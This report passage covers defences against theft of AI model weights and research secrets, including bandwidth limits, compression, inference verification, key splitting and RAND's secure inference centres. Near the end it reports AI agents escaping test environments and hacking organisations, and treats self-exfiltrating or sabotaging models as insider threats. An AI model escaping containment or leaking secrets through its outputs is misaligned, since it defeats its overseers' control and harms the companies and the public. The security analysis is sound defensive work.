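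How slow a theft of model weights needs to be depends on what the company expects to happen in the meantime. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) distinguish three speeds of theft in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Some thefts finish before anyone can react. Others take days or weeks, which gives security staff a chance to intervene. The slowest take months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. With tenfold compression, outbound limits of 1 Gbit/s, 1 Mbit/s and 10 kbit/s would produce these three cases respectively.

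A theft that takes weeks can still succeed if nobody notices it. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a 0.1% chance each day of detecting a careful attacker. At that rate, an 18.5-day theft would succeed 98% of the time and a 5.1-year theft about 16% of the time. Although the 0.1% is an assumption, the calculation shows why a company that doubts its monitoring needs a limit measured in kilobits.

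### Hardware limits and what they cost

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit at the boundary of each enclave, so that it would hold even if every other safeguard failed and nobody detected the theft. Their draft sets no figure and leaves each company to calculate one from the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The draft also says that the approach assumes the weights are much larger than anything the company needs to send out. If they aren't, the company needs other controls.

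A low limit would also make human review more practical. At 1 kbit/s, an enclave can release at most 10.8 megabytes a day, or about 1.8 million words of plain text. Fifteen full-time reviewers could read all of it. At 1 Mbit/s, the company would need 15,000.

A limit of 1 kbit/s would be enough for the metrics in the example, which need only 64 bits per second, but not for the logs, which need 8 Mbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues suggest placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and processing outputs there before they leave. A company could combine results into summaries, for instance, or remove the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. A powerful model in the enclave could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out.

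Anthropic had preliminary limits on outbound data in place by May 2025 but published no figures. It described them as more experimental than its other new security measures, and expected to lower them over time until it would be very difficult to steal model weights before anyone noticed. Setting the limits had already helped in another way, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

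Some legitimate transfers will exceed any useful limit, above all moving the weights to another site. Thiergart and colleagues require these to go on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers a two-terabyte drive within a day moves data at an average of 185 Mbit/s, far faster than the limit allows. The protection then depends on the encryption and on the people who handle the drive. Someone who has the drive needs only the key to read it, and a typical 256-bit key could pass through a 1 kbit/s limit in about a quarter of a second. Thiergart and colleagues therefore extend the two-person rule to the keys. One way to enforce it is to split a key so that neither person can decrypt the drive alone.

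Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network. This rule conflicts with training one model at several sites, which a company may want to do because no single site has enough power or chips. If two sites combined their updates to the model every ten seconds, they would make 8,640 exchanges a day. If each update were as large as the weights, a single uncompressed exchange would take 185 days at 1 Mbit/s, while couriers might manage one a day.

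Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may make such training infeasible or require very different methods. In their one speculative example, sites exchange updates on drives once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. They might relax the rule if encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough against a hostile state, but they leave open whether that is possible.

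The same conflict is an advantage for other purposes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses limiting the connections between groups of chips as a way to check compliance with an agreement not to train new models. Such limits could block training while still letting people use existing models.

### Compression on both sides

How far a thief could compress a model's weights is uncertain. Brown and colleagues reduced Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it further to recover lost accuracy. That is about a 14-fold reduction, although they describe it as 16-fold. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

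A model with 7 billion weights did worse. Compressing it roughly tenfold, to 1.52 bits per weight, lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing gets about 25%. But it received only a twentieth as much recovery training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite and suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might compress 160-fold. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test what the compressed model could do. Tenfold compression is therefore a realistic basis for a limit, but a cautious company should allow for a possible 100-fold.

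The company can do little to make its weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, its compressed file grew by only 3–10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that identifies each copy. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it could show investigators which site a stolen copy came from.

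A company can also compress its own outputs and then lower the limit. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used language models to compress chat text to about 18% of its original size without losing anything, and to about 9% with models adapted to the topic. When they had a model rewrite its answers to competition maths problems as briefly as possible before compressing them, the answers shrank to 3–4% of their original size.

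If the company compresses its responses to a tenth of their size, it can set R ten times lower and still send the same number of responses. In the formula, this cancels out a thief's tenfold compression of the weights. But compression requires the computers on both sides to make exactly the same predictions, because a tiny numerical difference can ruin the rest of a message. Reviewers also can't read compressed text, so they have to review the text before compression or after decompression.

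The same paper reports a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model answers them, so only ten bits have to cross the boundary. On easier tests, the small model then solved 23–72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model could solve. On harder tests, it solved 7–38% of such problems.

Those figures overstate how much the ten bits contributed, because the large model could see the correct answers when it replied. The small model also did nearly as well on many tests when it answered its own questions. On school maths problems, it corrected 19.1% of these failures by itself and 23.3% with the large model's help. On competition maths, it corrected 10.8% by itself and only 6.9% with help. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks such as giving advice. For now, a company should base its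 outbound limit on ordinary compression.

### Checking the model's responses

Once a model serves the public, its responses may add up to more data than its weights. Brown and colleagues consider a service with 100 million daily users and a model with 1.8 trillion weights. If each user receives 30 kilobytes of text a day, the responses total 3 terabytes a day, while the weights take up 3.6 terabytes. The company can't limit outgoing data to far less than the size of its model without cutting off customers. People also can't read everything that leaves, because that would take about four million full-time readers.

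Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, stealing the weights through such a service would take about 16 years without compression and six months with 32-fold compression. If each user also generated one image a day, it would take about four months without compression and four days with it. A company can reduce this risk by generating images on separate machines, so that the machines with the language model need only enough capacity for text.

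Software can check model responses more strictly than it can check most other exports, because the company knows how the responses should have been produced. A language model picks each word partly at random, but a computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can therefore recalculate which words the model should have chosen. The check has to tolerate small discrepancies, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

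Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested this approach on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, it cut the information an attacker could leak to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. With a one-terabyte model and about one terabyte of traffic a day, a theft would take over 200 days instead of one. If the thief could also compress the weights tenfold, it would take about 20 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, and the difference would matter greatly to the staff who investigate the alarms.

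The check also won't stop a model that reveals secrets as part of its normal behaviour, however accurate the calculations are, because it detects only responses that the model would not normally have produced. It doesn't apply to a researcher's report either, because no server can recalculate what the researcher should have written.

### Secrets too small to slow down

A page describing a new training method contains about two kilobytes of text and would take 16 seconds to leave at 1 kbit/s. The code for a complete training system, at 50,000 lines of 40 characters, would take only 4.4 hours. To delay a ten-kilobyte document by a year, the company would have to limit output to one bit every six and a half minutes, which is too slow to send even the metrics.

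Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say research secrets lack a natural "size defense". Their example is attention, the mechanism at the heart of modern language models. Experts at their workshop thought an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Thiergart (2025) likewise warned in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that a research secret can be just a couple of lines of code.

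Whether a stolen method is worth more than stolen weights depends on the thief. Weights are immediately useful to anyone who can run them. A method can improve every model the thief trains later, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A state with a large AI programme might therefore prefer the method, while a criminal group might prefer the weights.

Because outbound limits can't protect these secrets, a company has to control who learns them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information, staff and systems so that few people know a complete method. The strictest version would restrict researchers' travel and communication and might require government help. It would also slow the research, since people who can't discuss their work will repeat each other's mistakes. The company still needs someone who understands the subject to review written results,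 and this check has all the weaknesses of human review.

The threat to exports may also come from the AI system inside. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had left test environments, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider, although their draft does not yet include measures specific to this threat. A hardware limit is in one respect more effective against such a model than against a person, because the model can't carry a drive out of the building. However, the model could still disclose a short secret in the results it writes. Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that strong containment could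 provide more time, but that no design could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely.

### RAND's design for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a plan for data centres that would protect a model after training. The centres would only perform inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. They would aim for Security Level 5, the same level as Thiergart and colleagues' design. The plan divides each centre into strictly separate parts, uses data diodes, and relies on formal methods to prove mathematically that the rules for communication between the parts work as intended.

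RAND says that organisations could build such centres now with proven technology, but recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. Because the centres would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

These restrictions would be much harder to accept in training. Researchers change their code daily and bring in new data, and they need to see enough of a run to find out why it is failing. A training site also has to release the weights at least once if the model is to run anywhere else, while an inference centre can take weights in and never release them. A company with both kinds of site could limit these releases to one transfer per model version, on encrypted media, between two sites allowed to hold the weights.
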